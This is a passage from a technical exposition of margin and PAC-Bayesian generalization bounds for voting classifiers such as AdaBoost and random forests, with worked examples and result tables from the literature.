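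The training error was zero from the fifth round on, so it couldn't explain the improvement. But the share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% after five rounds to zero after 100. L̂_θ therefore fell while ln M stayed the same, which lowered the bound.

AdaBoost increases margins for a provable reason. If the rule in round t has a weighted training error of ε_t, then after T rounds

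L̂_θ ≤ the product over t of 2 √( ε_t^(1−θ) (1 − ε_t)^(1+θ) ).

If every rule has a weighted error of 0.3, the share of training examples with a margin of at most 0.1 is at most 0.011 after 100 rounds and 0.0001 after 200. The guarantee weakens if the weighted errors rise towards one half, as they tend to do in practice.

### Replacing the number of committees with a divergence

The union bound in step 2 treats all M^N committees alike, although a vote with evenly spread weights needs far less selection than a vote that relies on a few voters. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo (2001), in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, replaced this step with a PAC-Bayesian bound. The prior over committees draws N voters from π, and the posterior draws N voters from ρ. Just as the divergence doubles for pairs of voters, it is N · KL(ρ‖π) for committees of N voters, and this takes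 the place of N ln M:

P(vote errs) ≤ L̂_θ + 2 exp(−Nθ²/8) + √( ( N KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ) + 3 ln(N+1) + 2 ) / (2n − 1) ).

For the 100 stumps with a uniform prior, n = 2,000 and θ = 0.2, Langford and colleagues' choice of N, which is (4/θ²) ln(n/(KL(ρ‖π) + 1)) rounded up, gives:

| Weights | KL(ρ‖π) | Total slack |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 100 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Equal on 50 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Equal on 10 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
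| All on one | 4.61 | 0.93 |

The original bound gives 0.94 in every row. The gain is large when the weights stay close to the prior, but boosting usually picks a few voters from a very large class. With equal weights on 100 voters out of a million, the divergence is 9.2 and ln M is 13.8, so the dominant term shrinks by only a third.

Langford and colleagues illustrate the difference with 10,000 independent voters, each right 75% of the time, and samples of 10 to 150 examples. The best vote weights all the voters equally. On the smallest samples, AdaBoost put all its weight on one voter that happened to be right on every example. A second method, which weighted each voter by an exponential function of its training error, kept the divergence low at every sample size. Only the new bound gives a reason to prefer the second method over relying on a few voters that did well by chance.

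### The binomial bound

A committee can also give a bound with no threshold θ. If the error weight on an example is W, then at least half of N randomly drawn voters are wrong with probability

B_N(W) = sum over k ≥ N/2 of C(N, k) W^k (1 − W)^(N−k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N voters. When W is at least one half, this probability is also at least one half. So 2B_N(W) is never below the step function that marks the vote's errors, and

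P(vote errs) ≤ 2 E[B_N(W)].

This is the binomial bound, from work by John Shawe-Taylor and David Hardoon in 2009 and by Lacasse and co-authors in 2010. With N = 1 it is the factor-two bound. As N grows, B_N(W) approaches 0 for W below one half and 1 for W above it. The factor of two remains for every N, so the right-hand side approaches twice the vote's error rate (apart from ties).

Estimating the bound from a sample costs N times the divergence, as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once,

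kl( mean of B_N(W) on the sample ‖ E[B_N(W)] ) ≤ ( N KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Suppose N = 100, n = 2,000, and the committees almost never err on the sample. The bound on the vote is then about 0.075 for equal weights on 50 of the 100 stumps, and 0.22 for equal weights on ten. If the weights equal the prior, the divergence is zero, so N can be arbitrarily large without loosening the bound, which is 0.0075.

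Zantedeschi and colleagues compared these bounds on an artificial problem with two interlocking half-circles, using 16 or 128 stumps as voters. Minimizing the factor-two bound, the tandem bound or the C-bound put the weight on too few stumps to separate the classes well. Minimizing the binomial bound with N = 100 used more stumps and separated the classes, but the bound on the resulting vote was loose.

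### The dispute over boosting

If large margins explain why boosting works, an algorithm that produces larger margins should do better. In *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, Breiman (1999) tested this with arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost whose smallest training margin converges to the largest achievable value. He also proved a sharper bound for votes in which every training margin exceeds θ. Its main term is of order ln M · ln n/(θ²n), without the square root. With M = 100, θ = 0.2 and a million examples, this is 0.0016 ignoring constants, compared with 0.04 with the square root.

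Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but had a higher test error in almost every case, although Breiman's bound suggested that its error would be lower. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment. Like Breiman, they used decision trees with 16 leaves as voters, but they ran both algorithms for 500 rounds, because the difference in margins was not clear before that. Each cell gives AdaBoost first and arc-gv second:

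| Data set | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Average tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Reyzin and Schapire reproduced Breiman's result but found that arc-gv had also built deeper trees. They argue that deeper trees come from a richer class and overfit more easily, so the two algorithms differed in more than their margins. Consistent with this, arc-gv's individual trees had a larger gap between training and test error than AdaBoost's on all five data sets.

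The reply is plausible but not conclusive. On the digits 1 and 7, the tree depths are nearly the same, yet arc-gv's error is still almost twice AdaBoost's. The 1998 theorem also doesn't give a tighter bound for shallower trees, because its M counts all the trees an algorithm could have chosen, and both algorithms chose from the same set of trees with 16 leaves. To get a tighter bound from AdaBoost's shallower trees, we would have to give such trees a larger share of the failure probability in advance, as in the Occam's razor bound.

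Reyzin and Schapire then removed the difference in complexity by using decision stumps. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five data sets, and this time its margins were larger on average (0.27 against 0.07 for arc-gv on the breast cancer data). Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three data sets, but its other margins were generally smaller. These results fit the 1998 bound, which depends on the whole distribution of margins through L̂_θ, not only on the smallest margin.

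All of these experiments used between 315 and 1,000 training examples, far too few for the bound to be meaningful. They can show whether margins and test errors vary together, but they can't contradict the theorem.

One theoretical problem remained. Breiman's bound, which depends on the smallest margin, was sharper than the 1998 bound, which seemed to suggest that the smallest margin mattered most. In 2013, Wei Gao and Zhi-Hua Zhou proved a bound that includes both as special cases. Write A for (ln M · ln n)/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all votes,

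P(vote errs) ≤ L̂_θ + c( √(L̂_θ A) + A ),

where c is a constant. When L̂_θ is zero, this is Breiman's bound. When it is large, it has the same form as the 1998 bound. A single very small margin now costs little, because we can choose a θ above it and pay only for a slightly larger L̂_θ.

### How much a margin bound can be improved

In *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019), Allan Grønlund and co-authors proved that on some problems a vote with good training margins still has an error rate nearly as high as Gao and Zhou's bound allows. Therefore, no bound that uses only the margins, the sample size and the size of the class can be much better. They suggested looking for other properties of a vote that might explain its error rate. In 2020 they strengthened the lower bound and also found that Gao and Zhou's bound doesn't adequately explain how well modern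 gradient boosting works.

The remaining gap was a logarithm. The upper bound had ln n inside the square root where the 2020 lower bound had ln(e/L̂_θ). Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, closed it with a new upper bound:

P(vote errs) ≤ L̂_θ + c( √( L̂_θ ( ln(e/L̂_θ) ln M/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(θ²n/ln M) ln M/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

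This matches the lower bound up to the constant c, except possibly when n is exponentially large in a power of M. With a million examples and L̂_θ = 0.1, replacing the logarithm roughly halves the square-root term.

Larsen and Schalburg's proof also starts from random committees. The 1998 proof bounds the difference between vote and committee separately on new data and on the sample, and discards two negative terms. Larsen and Schalburg keep those terms, so the error from using a committee on new data nearly cancels against a similar quantity on the sample, and only the difference between the two needs a bound.

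For infinite classes of VC dimension d, a small gap is still open. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, improved the upper bound by nearly a logarithmic factor, and they used it to study how good AdaBoost can be. Suppose that some voter always has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ, and that AdaBoost finds such a voter in every round. After enough rounds, every training margin is at least a constant times γ, so a margin bound applies with L̂_θ = 0. It limits AdaBoost's error rate to about

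d ln(γ²n/d)/(γ²n),

up to constants and a factor that grows extremely slowly. An earlier lower bound shows that AdaBoost really does this badly on some problems. The best possible algorithm achieves an error rate of order d/(γ²n), without the logarithm. For d = 10, γ = 0.1 and a million examples, the logarithm is about 7.

So AdaBoost is not optimal in this setting, and the margin analysis describes its worst case almost exactly. Høgsgaard and Larsen also show that training AdaBoost on three independent samples and taking a majority vote of the three resulting classifiers removes the logarithm. This gives the optimal rate for the error averaged over samples, which is a weaker guarantee than one that holds with high probability.

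These results settle how the error can depend on n, M and θ, but they leave the constant c unspecified, so they can't give a numerical error bound for a particular vote.

### Margin bounds that are informative on real data

Biggs, Zantedeschi and Guedj (2022), in *On Margins and Generalisation for Voting Classifiers*, calculated margin bounds with explicit constants on real data. Gao and Zhou's bound and an improved version of the PAC-Bayesian committee bound were often weak or vacuous, so Biggs and colleagues replaced the random committee with a different randomization that adds a smaller penalty to the bound.

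Instead of drawing N voters, they draw a complete set of random weights from a Dirichlet distribution with mean ρ. A number K controls how tightly the random weights cluster around ρ, and so plays the role of N. The prior is the uniform distribution over all sets of weights. Let D be the divergence between these two distributions, and let

r = exp(−(K+1)θ²/4)

limit the chance that the random weights change a margin by too much. (Biggs and colleagues define the margin as half the usual one, so the exponent looks different in their paper.) For a θ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ and K at once,

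P(vote errs) ≤ r + the largest p with kl( L̂_θ + r ‖ p ) ≤ ( D + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The difference can be large. Suppose the best of the 100 stumps has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, with n = 2,000 and θ = 0.2. Langford and colleagues' bound uses 664 draws with a divergence of 1.61 each, or 1,072 in total, and has a slack of 0.60. With K = 1,000, the Dirichlet divergence is 111 and r is 0.00005. The slack is then only 0.17, even after applying Pinsker's inequality.

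The new bound has two weaknesses. D is infinite if any voter has a weight of exactly zero, whereas zero weights cause no problem for the older bounds. D also grows with the number of voters, from 17 with ten voters to 76 with 100 when the weights are equal and K = 1,000.

Biggs and colleagues tested the bound with δ = 0.05 on data sets of 306 to 70,000 examples. The voters were either decision stumps fixed in advance or ten trees from a random forest. The trees were trained on half of the training data, and the other half was used to set the weights and compute the bound. On the five data sets with two labels, the new bound was far below the older margin bounds in almost all cases, and sometimes close to the test error.

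The new margin bound was also computed for weights that earlier methods had chosen by minimizing the factor-two bound, the tandem bound, the binomial bound or a doubled Dirichlet bound. With forest voters on ten data sets, it was always lower than the bound the method had minimized. On most of the data sets, it was very close to a bound from a separate test set.

The forest results come from an easy case for the Dirichlet bound, since there were only ten voters and each was accurate. The stumps were harder. On Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the older margin bounds were lower at first. The new one beat them only after a wider search over K reduced it to 0.36.

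## Choosing the prior, the voters and the weights

Using a PAC-Bayesian bound requires choosing the voters, a prior over them and the weights of the vote. The weights may depend on the sample in any way, but the voters and the prior must be chosen independently of it.

### What independence from the sample requires

The proof swaps the order of two averages, one over samples and one over the prior. This works only if the voters and their prior weights do not depend on the sample. They may come from other data, as long as that data is independent of the sample. The exact requirement is that, given the voters and the prior, the n examples used to compute the training errors are still independent draws from the data source.

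Every choice that shaped the voters counts, including the features they use, their thresholds, and any decision to drop a voter because it did badly on the sample.

The birthday problem shows how wrong the bound can be when a user ignores this. Suppose the university has a million students, and the class contains every rule that assigns "odd" or "even" to each student number. The sample contains 2,000 different students. Let ρ divide the weight equally among the rules that fit the sample perfectly, so the average training error is zero. For any student outside the sample, half of these rules give the wrong answer, so the expected loss is 0.499.

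The bound is valid with a uniform prior over the whole class. Each of the 2,000 examples halves the number of rules that still fit, so the divergence is 2,000 ln 2, or 1,386. With δ = 0.05, the kl form gives a bound of 0.502, just above the true value.

If the user discards every rule that makes a mistake on the sample and puts a uniform prior on the rest, the prior equals the posterior, the divergence is zero, and the same formula gives 0.004. This bound is false for every such sample, although the formula should fail on at most 5% of samples. The result is the same whether the user describes the surviving rules as a prior or as the set of voters.

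A poor prior loosens the bound but never makes it false. The best of the 100 stumps has a training error of 0.20. With λ fixed at 349, its bound is 0.244 under a uniform prior, and would be 0.270 if the teacher had thought it unpromising and given it a prior weight of one in a million. Only a prior weight of exactly zero makes the bound useless, because the divergence is then infinite.

### Holding out data for the prior

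The simplest way to learn a prior is to split the sample, use one part to find promising voters, and compute the bound on the other part. In *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace this method to a 2007 paper by Amiran Ambroladze and co-authors, who found that it doesn't always help. Learning the prior this way reduces the divergence, but it also leaves fewer examples for computing the bound.

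Suppose the split is into halves and the average training error stays the same. Let K₀ be the divergence from a prior fixed in advance and K₁ the divergence from the learned prior. With the best λ for each, the split lowers the bound only if

2K₁ + ln(1/δ) < K₀.

For the best of 100 stumps, K₀ is 4.61. If the first half of the data is already enough to identify this stump, K₁ is zero, and the slack falls from 0.044 to 0.039. In the square-root form, which has the extra term ln(2√n), the same split raises the slack from 0.055 to 0.060. Splitting is much more useful with large or infinite classes, where K₀ can be in the hundreds.

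In 2019 Zakaria Mhammedi and co-authors used the same split, but also trained a single reference rule on the first part. They then used the second part to bound the reference rule's expected loss and the difference between the posterior's loss and the reference rule's. The first bound needs no divergence term because the reference rule is already fixed. The difference is easier to estimate if the two predictors make similar mistakes, because it then varies little from example to example. The sample size in both bounds is still only that of the second part.

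### Two halves that test each other's voters

Training the voters on half of the examples leaves the other half unused in building them. Zantedeschi and colleagues avoid this by training one set of voters on each half and testing each set on the other half. They state the result for distributions over votes, but it also holds for distributions over single voters.

Let S₁ be the first m examples and S₂ the other n − m. The prior π₁ and posterior ρ₁ are distributions over the voters trained on S₁, and π₂ and ρ₂ are distributions over those trained on S₂. For a mixing share p between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, let

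- q̂ = p × (average error of ρ₂ on S₁) + (1 − p) × (average error of ρ₁ on S₂)
- q = p × (expected loss of ρ₂) + (1 − p) × (expected loss of ρ₁).

With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ₁ and ρ₂ at once,

kl(q̂‖q) ≤ p ( KL(ρ₂‖π₂) + ln(4√m/δ) )/m + (1 − p)( KL(ρ₁‖π₁) + ln(4√(n−m)/δ) )/(n − m).

To prove this, apply the kl form once to each set of voters, with a failure probability of δ/2 each. Both inequalities then hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Since kl is convex in its two arguments together, the divergence between the mixtures is at most the mixture of the divergences. (The theorem as printed has a smaller logarithmic term, but the two inequalities in its proof add up to the one given here.)

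The mixture q is the expected loss of the randomized classifier with weights pρ₂ + (1 − p)ρ₁ over all the voters, so doubling the bound on q gives a bound on the loss of the voters' combined vote.

With equal halves and p = 1/2, the right-hand side is the average of the two numerators divided by n/2. Every example helps train some voters and test others, but the effective sample size is only n/2. For n = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and zero divergence, the right-hand side is 0.0078, compared with 0.0037 for voters fixed in advance.

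### Out-of-bag examples

Bagging trains each tree in a random forest on n examples drawn with replacement from the n training examples. The draws miss a little over a third of the examples, and these form the tree's out-of-bag set, which can serve as its test data.

Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin (2018), in *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests*, compute each tree's error on its own out-of-bag set and use the size of the smallest such set as the sample size in the bound. The bound holds even though the trees have different test sets and one tree's test examples are another tree's training examples, because the proof bounds the exponential moment of each voter separately before averaging under the prior. The random draws that select each tree's training examples must not depend on the data.

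This reduces the effective sample size to about n/3, compared with n for voters fixed in advance, but every example can be used to train the forest. Lorenzen and colleagues compared this with holding out half of the available data to test the finished forest as a single fixed rule, for which the bound needs neither a divergence term nor a factor of two. The error rates below come from a separate test set.

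| Data set | Out-of-bag: test error | Out-of-bag: bound | Held-out: test error | Held-out: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.428 | 0.154 | 0.169 |
| Letters D and O | 0.045 | 0.216 | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.088 | 0.627 | 0.142 | 0.221 |

Holding out half the data gave the lower bound on all 14 data sets. But the forest trained on less data had a higher test error on 11 of them and a lower error on only one. Holding out data therefore makes sense when the user wants the lowest bound rather than the most accurate forest.

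Masegosa and colleagues tried drawing n/2 examples per tree instead of n to enlarge the small out-of-bag sets that pairs of trees share. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, this raised the smallest shared set from about 7,300 to 20,300 examples, out of 56,000. The tandem bound fell on 13 of 17 data sets, usually with only a small rise in test error. It rose on three, including MNIST, where it went from 0.36 to 0.38 because the trees became less accurate. On the remaining data set, it was above 1 with both sample sizes.

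### Updating the prior in stages

A Bayesian can use the posterior from one update as the prior for the next without losing information. With the held-out method, a second update would leave even fewer examples for the bound, and the bound would not reflect whether the prior was learned from ten examples or ten thousand. Recursive PAC-Bayes, a method by Wu and colleagues, keeps the information about how reliable the prior is.

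Split the sample into S₁ and S₂, and learn π from S₁ only. For a number γ chosen without using S₂,

E_ρ L = ( E_ρ L − γ E_π L ) + γ E_π L.

The last term is a multiple of E_π L, the expected loss of the randomized classifier with weights π. Because π is a posterior relative to an earlier prior π₀, fixed in advance, it may depend on the sample. The user can therefore bound E_π L on the whole sample, including the part that produced π. The term in brackets is an excess loss. Its bound uses π as the prior, so only S₂ can be used. On one example, the excess loss is −γ, 0, 1 − γ or 1. Wu and colleagues extend the split-kl inequality to losses with more than three values.

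The same decomposition applies to E_π L, which gives a recursion over T stages. The distribution πₜ depends on parts 1 to t of the data, and the bound for stage t uses parts t to T:

bound on πₜ = bound on the excess loss + γₜ × bound on πₜ₋₁.

Part t therefore serves both to learn πₜ and to test it. Each stage has a failure probability of δ/T, which adds only ln T to the logarithms.

Wu and colleagues tested the method with randomized neural networks, not votes, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Each dataset has 60,000 training examples. They set γ to 1/2 at every stage. With eight stages, the parts grew from 469 examples to 30,000, so the first bound used all 60,000 examples and the last used 30,000. The loose first-stage bound had a weight of only 1/128 in the final result.

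| Method | MNIST: test error | MNIST: bound | Fashion: test error | Fashion: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed in advance | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Prior from half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| The same, with a reference rule | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

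With two stages, the recursive method gives a worse bound than the reference-rule method, and it needs more stages to give a better one. On MNIST, the eight-stage bound is better only because its network is more accurate. It is 0.061 above that network's test error, while the reference-rule bound is 0.041 above the test error of its own network. Each stage moves a short distance from the previous one, so the networks can fit the data more closely for the same total penalty.

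### Weights that minimize the bound

Because the bound holds for all weights at once, the user can choose the weights that make it lowest. For a fixed λ, only two terms of the bound depend on ρ, and minimizing them means minimizing

λ E_ρ L̂ + KL(ρ‖π).

The proof of the change-of-measure inequality already contains the solution. Let

ρ_λ(h) = π(h) exp(−λL̂(h)) / Z, where Z = E_π exp(−λL̂).

Substituting f = −λL̂ into the identity behind that inequality gives

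λ E_ρ L̂ + KL(ρ‖π) = KL(ρ‖ρ_λ) − ln Z.

The term ln Z doesn't depend on ρ, and the divergence on the right is zero only when ρ = ρ_λ. So the best weights are ρ_λ, known as exponential weights or the Gibbs posterior. One extra mistake on the sample multiplies a voter's weight by exp(−λ/n).

Take three voters with 400, 410 and 440 mistakes on 2,000 examples, a prior of 1/3 each, and λ = 200. Their training errors are 0.200, 0.205 and 0.220. The common factor exp(−40) cancels, which leaves weights in the proportions

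1 : exp(−1) : exp(−4) = 1 : 0.368 : 0.018.

Dividing by their sum, 1.386, gives 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013. With δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

| Weights | Average training error | KL(ρ‖π) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.2083 | 0 | 0.2358 |
| All on the best | 0.2000 | 1.099 | 0.2330 |
| Exponential | 0.2016 | 0.454 | 0.2313 |

The user has to fix λ in advance here. The explicit bound with the parameter η removes this restriction. For a fixed η, the best weights are again exponential, with λ = ηn. For fixed weights, the best η has a closed form:

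η = 2 / ( 1 + √( 1 + 2n E_ρ L̂ / ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) ) ).

In 2017, Niklas Thiemann and co-authors proposed alternating between these two updates and proved that the procedure reaches the global minimum under certain conditions. Neither update can raise the bound.

For the three voters, equal weights give η = 0.172, or λ = 345. The next weights are 0.848, 0.151 and 0.001, which give λ = 365. Another round changes the weights to 0.860, 0.139 and 0.001 and leaves λ at 365 to the nearest whole number. By then the bound has fallen from 0.252 to 0.246. It is higher than in the table because it includes the term ln(2√n), which allows λ to be chosen from the data.

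### A lower bound can mean a worse vote

Exponential weights depend only on each voter's mistakes, but the vote's accuracy also depends on whether the voters make mistakes on the same examples. Suppose no two of the three voters are wrong on the same example in the sample. With equal weights, W is at most 1/3 on every example, so the vote makes no mistakes on the sample. After the alternating updates, the first voter has 86% of the weight and decides every vote, so the vote makes the same 400 mistakes as that voter. The updates improve the factor-two bound from 0.504 to 0.491 but raise the vote's training error from 0 to 0.20.

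The tandem loss ranks the two sets of weights the other way round. Four times the tandem loss on the sample is 0.28 for equal weights and 0.61 for the others. If we minimize the tandem bound for a fixed η, the weights satisfy

ρ(h) ∝ π(h) exp( −ηn × sum over h′ of ρ(h′)L̂(h, h′) ),

where L̂(h, h′) is the share of examples on which h and h′ are both wrong. A voter now loses weight for mistakes it shares with the rest of the vote, so an inaccurate voter can keep its weight if its mistakes are unusual. The weights appear on both sides, so Masegosa and colleagues find them by gradient descent. With out-of-bag estimates, this may reach only a local minimum.

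They compared the two approaches on 17 data sets with about 3,000 to 70,000 examples. After setting aside 20% of each data set for testing, they trained a forest of 100 trees on the rest. They then chose the weights by minimizing either the factor-two bound or the tandem bound on out-of-bag examples, with a uniform prior and δ = 0.05. The table gives average test errors over 50 repetitions for some of the data sets.

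| Data set | Equal weights | Factor-two bound minimized | Tandem bound minimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.031 | 0.160 | 0.032 |
| Letter | 0.036 | 0.150 | 0.038 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.119 |
| Splice | 0.030 | 0.113 | 0.030 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.0402 | 0.0719 | 0.0396 |
| Adult | 0.169 | 0.191 | 0.170 |

Minimizing the factor-two bound raised the test error on 16 of the 17 data sets. The exception was Mushroom, where no method made any errors. On MNIST, single trees had an average error of 18.7% and the resulting vote had an error of 16.0%. The vote lost most of the benefit of having 100 trees because nearly all the weight had gone to a few of the best ones.

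The weights chosen with the tandem bound avoided this damage but hardly improved on equal weights. Their test error was lower on five data sets, higher on 11 and equal on one, and nearly all the differences were tiny. The trees in a random forest are built in the same way and have similar accuracy, so reweighting them may help little. The experiment doesn't show how the method would do with voters of very different quality.

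Lorenzen and colleagues had seen the same conflict in tests on seven data sets. Minimizing the factor-two bound raised the test error on four of them and lowered it on one, tic-tac-toe. They also minimized a version of the C-bound that can move weight only between a tree and its negated copy, which always predicts the opposite label. Since the trees were much more accurate than their negated copies, the trees' weights stayed almost equal, and the test error changed on only one data set.

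### How much weight to give the training errors

Even for the randomized classifier, exponential weights can react too strongly to the sample. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study what happens as the sample grows if the weights minimize

n H₂(E_ρ L̂) + c KL(ρ‖π),

where H₂(q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q. The multiplier c works in the opposite direction to λ, so a large c holds the weights close to the prior. The solution again has exponential weights, with

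λ = (n/c) ln( (1 − q)/q ),

where q is the resulting average training error.

The choice c = 1 has a Bayesian meaning. It gives the posterior from Bayes' rule under the assumption that some rule in the class is correct and that noise flips each label with the same probability, which the user estimates from the data. But if the assumption is wrong, this posterior can overfit however large the sample is. Zhu and colleagues work out the worst case exactly, assuming that some distribution at a limited divergence from the prior has an expected loss L* below one half:

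| Multiplier c | Worst case as n grows |
|---|---|
| Shrinks to zero | The error can approach 1 |
| Fixed | The error can stay above L* |
| Grows, but more slowly than n/ln n | The error falls to L* or below |
| Grows faster than n | The weights can stay too close to the prior |

For c = 1, the worst-case limit is 1 − 2^(−H₂(L*)), with the entropy in bits. If L* is 0.10, the error can settle at 0.28. The proof uses a prior over one good rule and infinitely many bad ones. There are so many bad rules that one always fits the sample well enough by luck to take the weight from the good rule.

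The best c is of order √n, up to a logarithmic factor, and the error then approaches L* at a rate of about 1/√n. Minimizing a PAC-Bayesian bound leads to a similar choice, because the λ from the alternating updates and the corresponding c both grow roughly as √n when the average training error and the divergence settle at positive values. For the three voters, λ = 365 corresponds to c = 7.6, and ten extra mistakes divide a voter's weight by about 6. With c = 1, each extra mistake would divide it by about 4, so ten would divide it by about a million.

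The worst case occurs only with an infinite class. With a fixed, finite set of voters, all the training errors converge to the expected losses, so learning with c = 1 still eventually finds the best voter. The results also concern the randomized classifier and don't establish which c gives the best vote. Zhu and colleagues show that a full Bayesian posterior, which averages over the noise level instead of estimating it, can overfit just as badly. Whether a growing c always prevents this overfitting for the full posterior is an open question.

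## Bounding the error of the vote directly

The factor-two bound is loose because it bounds the error of the vote through the errors of single voters. PAC-Bayesian theorems hold for any class of rules, and a weighted vote is a rule, so we can apply them directly to a class whose members are votes.

This class is infinite, with one vote for each set of weights, so the prior Q₀ and the posterior Q are now distributions over sets of weights. ρ still stands for one set of weights, and L_V(ρ) and L̂_V(ρ) are the expected loss and training error of the vote that uses it.

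### Drawing a whole vote

Zantedeschi and colleagues apply the kl form of the PAC-Bayesian bound to this class. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

kl( E_Q L̂_V ‖ E_Q L_V ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The bound covers a stochastic vote, which draws a new set of weights from Q for each prediction and outputs the label that wins under those weights. The bound has no factor of two because E_Q L_V is already the error rate of this predictor, though the predictor is still random.

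To compute the bound, we need the average training error over the votes that Q could produce. Zantedeschi and colleagues obtain a formula for this average using Dirichlet distributions. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter α(h) for each voter. If K is the sum of the parameters, the mean weight of voter h is α(h)/K, and a larger K keeps the drawn weights closer to these means. If every parameter is 1, all sets of weights are equally likely.

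For one example, let A be the total of the parameters of the voters that are right and B the total for the voters that are wrong. When we add up some of the weights in a Dirichlet draw, the sum follows a beta distribution. The error weight W therefore has a beta distribution with parameters B and A, and the drawn vote errs with probability

P(W ≥ 1/2) = I(A, B),

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function at 1/2. When A and B are whole numbers, I(A, B) is the probability of at least A heads in A + B − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With more than two labels, it is an upper bound on the probability of an error.

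For the three stumps with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the parameters could be 5, 3 and 2. Only the second stump is wrong about the student who passes with a grade of 64, so A = 7 and B = 3. The probability that the drawn vote errs equals the probability of at least 7 heads in 9 fair coin tosses, which is 46/512, or about 0.09. A single voter drawn by weight errs with probability 0.3. With parameters of 50, 30 and 20, the drawn vote's error probability falls to about 0.00002.

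The formula depends on only two sums, however many voters there are, and is differentiable, so gradient descent can minimize the whole bound. Its derivatives can be slow to evaluate. As an alternative, Zantedeschi and colleagues average over a few random draws during training and replace the step at W = 1/2 with a steep smooth curve.

### The price of a distribution over votes

In the earlier example of 101 independent voters, each wrong 30% of the time, the prior and the posterior were both uniform. Setting every Dirichlet parameter to 1 in both distributions matches that choice and makes the divergence zero. The drawn vote then has an average error of 0.0016. With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.008, compared with 0.68 for the factor-two bound and 0.48 for the tandem bound.

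This is an easy case because the weights do not depend on the sample. The divergence grows quickly when Q becomes more concentrated or moves away from the prior. Raising every parameter from 1 to 10 leaves the mean weights equal but gives a divergence of 77. The bound then rises from 0.008 to 0.041, even though the drawn vote now almost never errs. Once K is large, multiplying it by ten adds about ((M − 1)/2) ln 10 to the divergence, which is 2.3 for three voters and 115 for 101 voters.

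Moving the weights also makes the divergence large. If we raise the parameters of ten of the 101 voters from 1 to 50 and leave the others at 1, those ten have 85% of the mean weight, and the divergence is 154. For a randomized classifier with the same mean weights, the divergence from equal weights is 1.5. The binomial bound multiplies this 1.5 by the size of the committee, so with N = 100 the result would also be about 154.

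Zantedeschi and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also does not account for redundancy among the voters. If the 100 stumps form ten groups with identical predictions, the penalty still counts 100 voters, although ten stumps, one from each group, could produce the same votes. They address this by learning a small number of strong voters, which requires separate data or cross-testing two halves of the data.

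The prior can help too. Setting its parameters below 1 favors votes in which a few voters have most of the weight, while setting them above 1 favors nearly equal weights.

Users who want a single, repeatable vote can take the mean weights α(h)/K, but then a factor of two returns. Whenever the vote with the mean weights errs, B is at least A, so a drawn vote errs on that example with probability at least one half. Hence

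L_V(mean weights) ≤ 2 E_Q L_V.

In the example, this gives 0.016 for the equally weighted vote. The factor of two loosens the bound much less here than in the ordinary factor-two bound because it doubles the error of a random vote instead of the error of a random voter. The margin bound of Biggs and colleagues uses the same distributions but replaces the factor with a condition on the training margins.

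### Drawing one vote and keeping it

We can also draw a set of weights once, after training, and use the resulting vote for every prediction. A disintegrated PAC-Bayesian bound covers a single rule drawn this way. Bastian and colleagues trace the idea to 2007 work by Olivier Catoni and by Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret. They use a general theorem that Omar Rivasplata and co-authors proved in 2020.

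The theorem concerns any learning algorithm that turns a sample S into a posterior ρ_S over a class of rules. Draw one rule h from ρ_S. For any function f of the rule and the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ,

f(h, S) ≤ ln( ρ_S(h)/π(h) ) + ln( E_S E_π exp(f) / δ ).

The logarithm of a single ratio has taken the place of the divergence. The proof is shorter than the proof of the ordinary bound. Consider the quantity

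exp(f(h, S)) × π(h)/ρ_S(h).

To average the quantity over the draw of h, we multiply it by ρ_S(h) and sum over h. The factor ρ_S(h) cancels, leaving a sum that is at most E_π exp(f). We then average over samples and apply Markov's inequality to the quantity, which gives the theorem without a change of measure.

With f = n kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)), we get the same constants as in the kl form:

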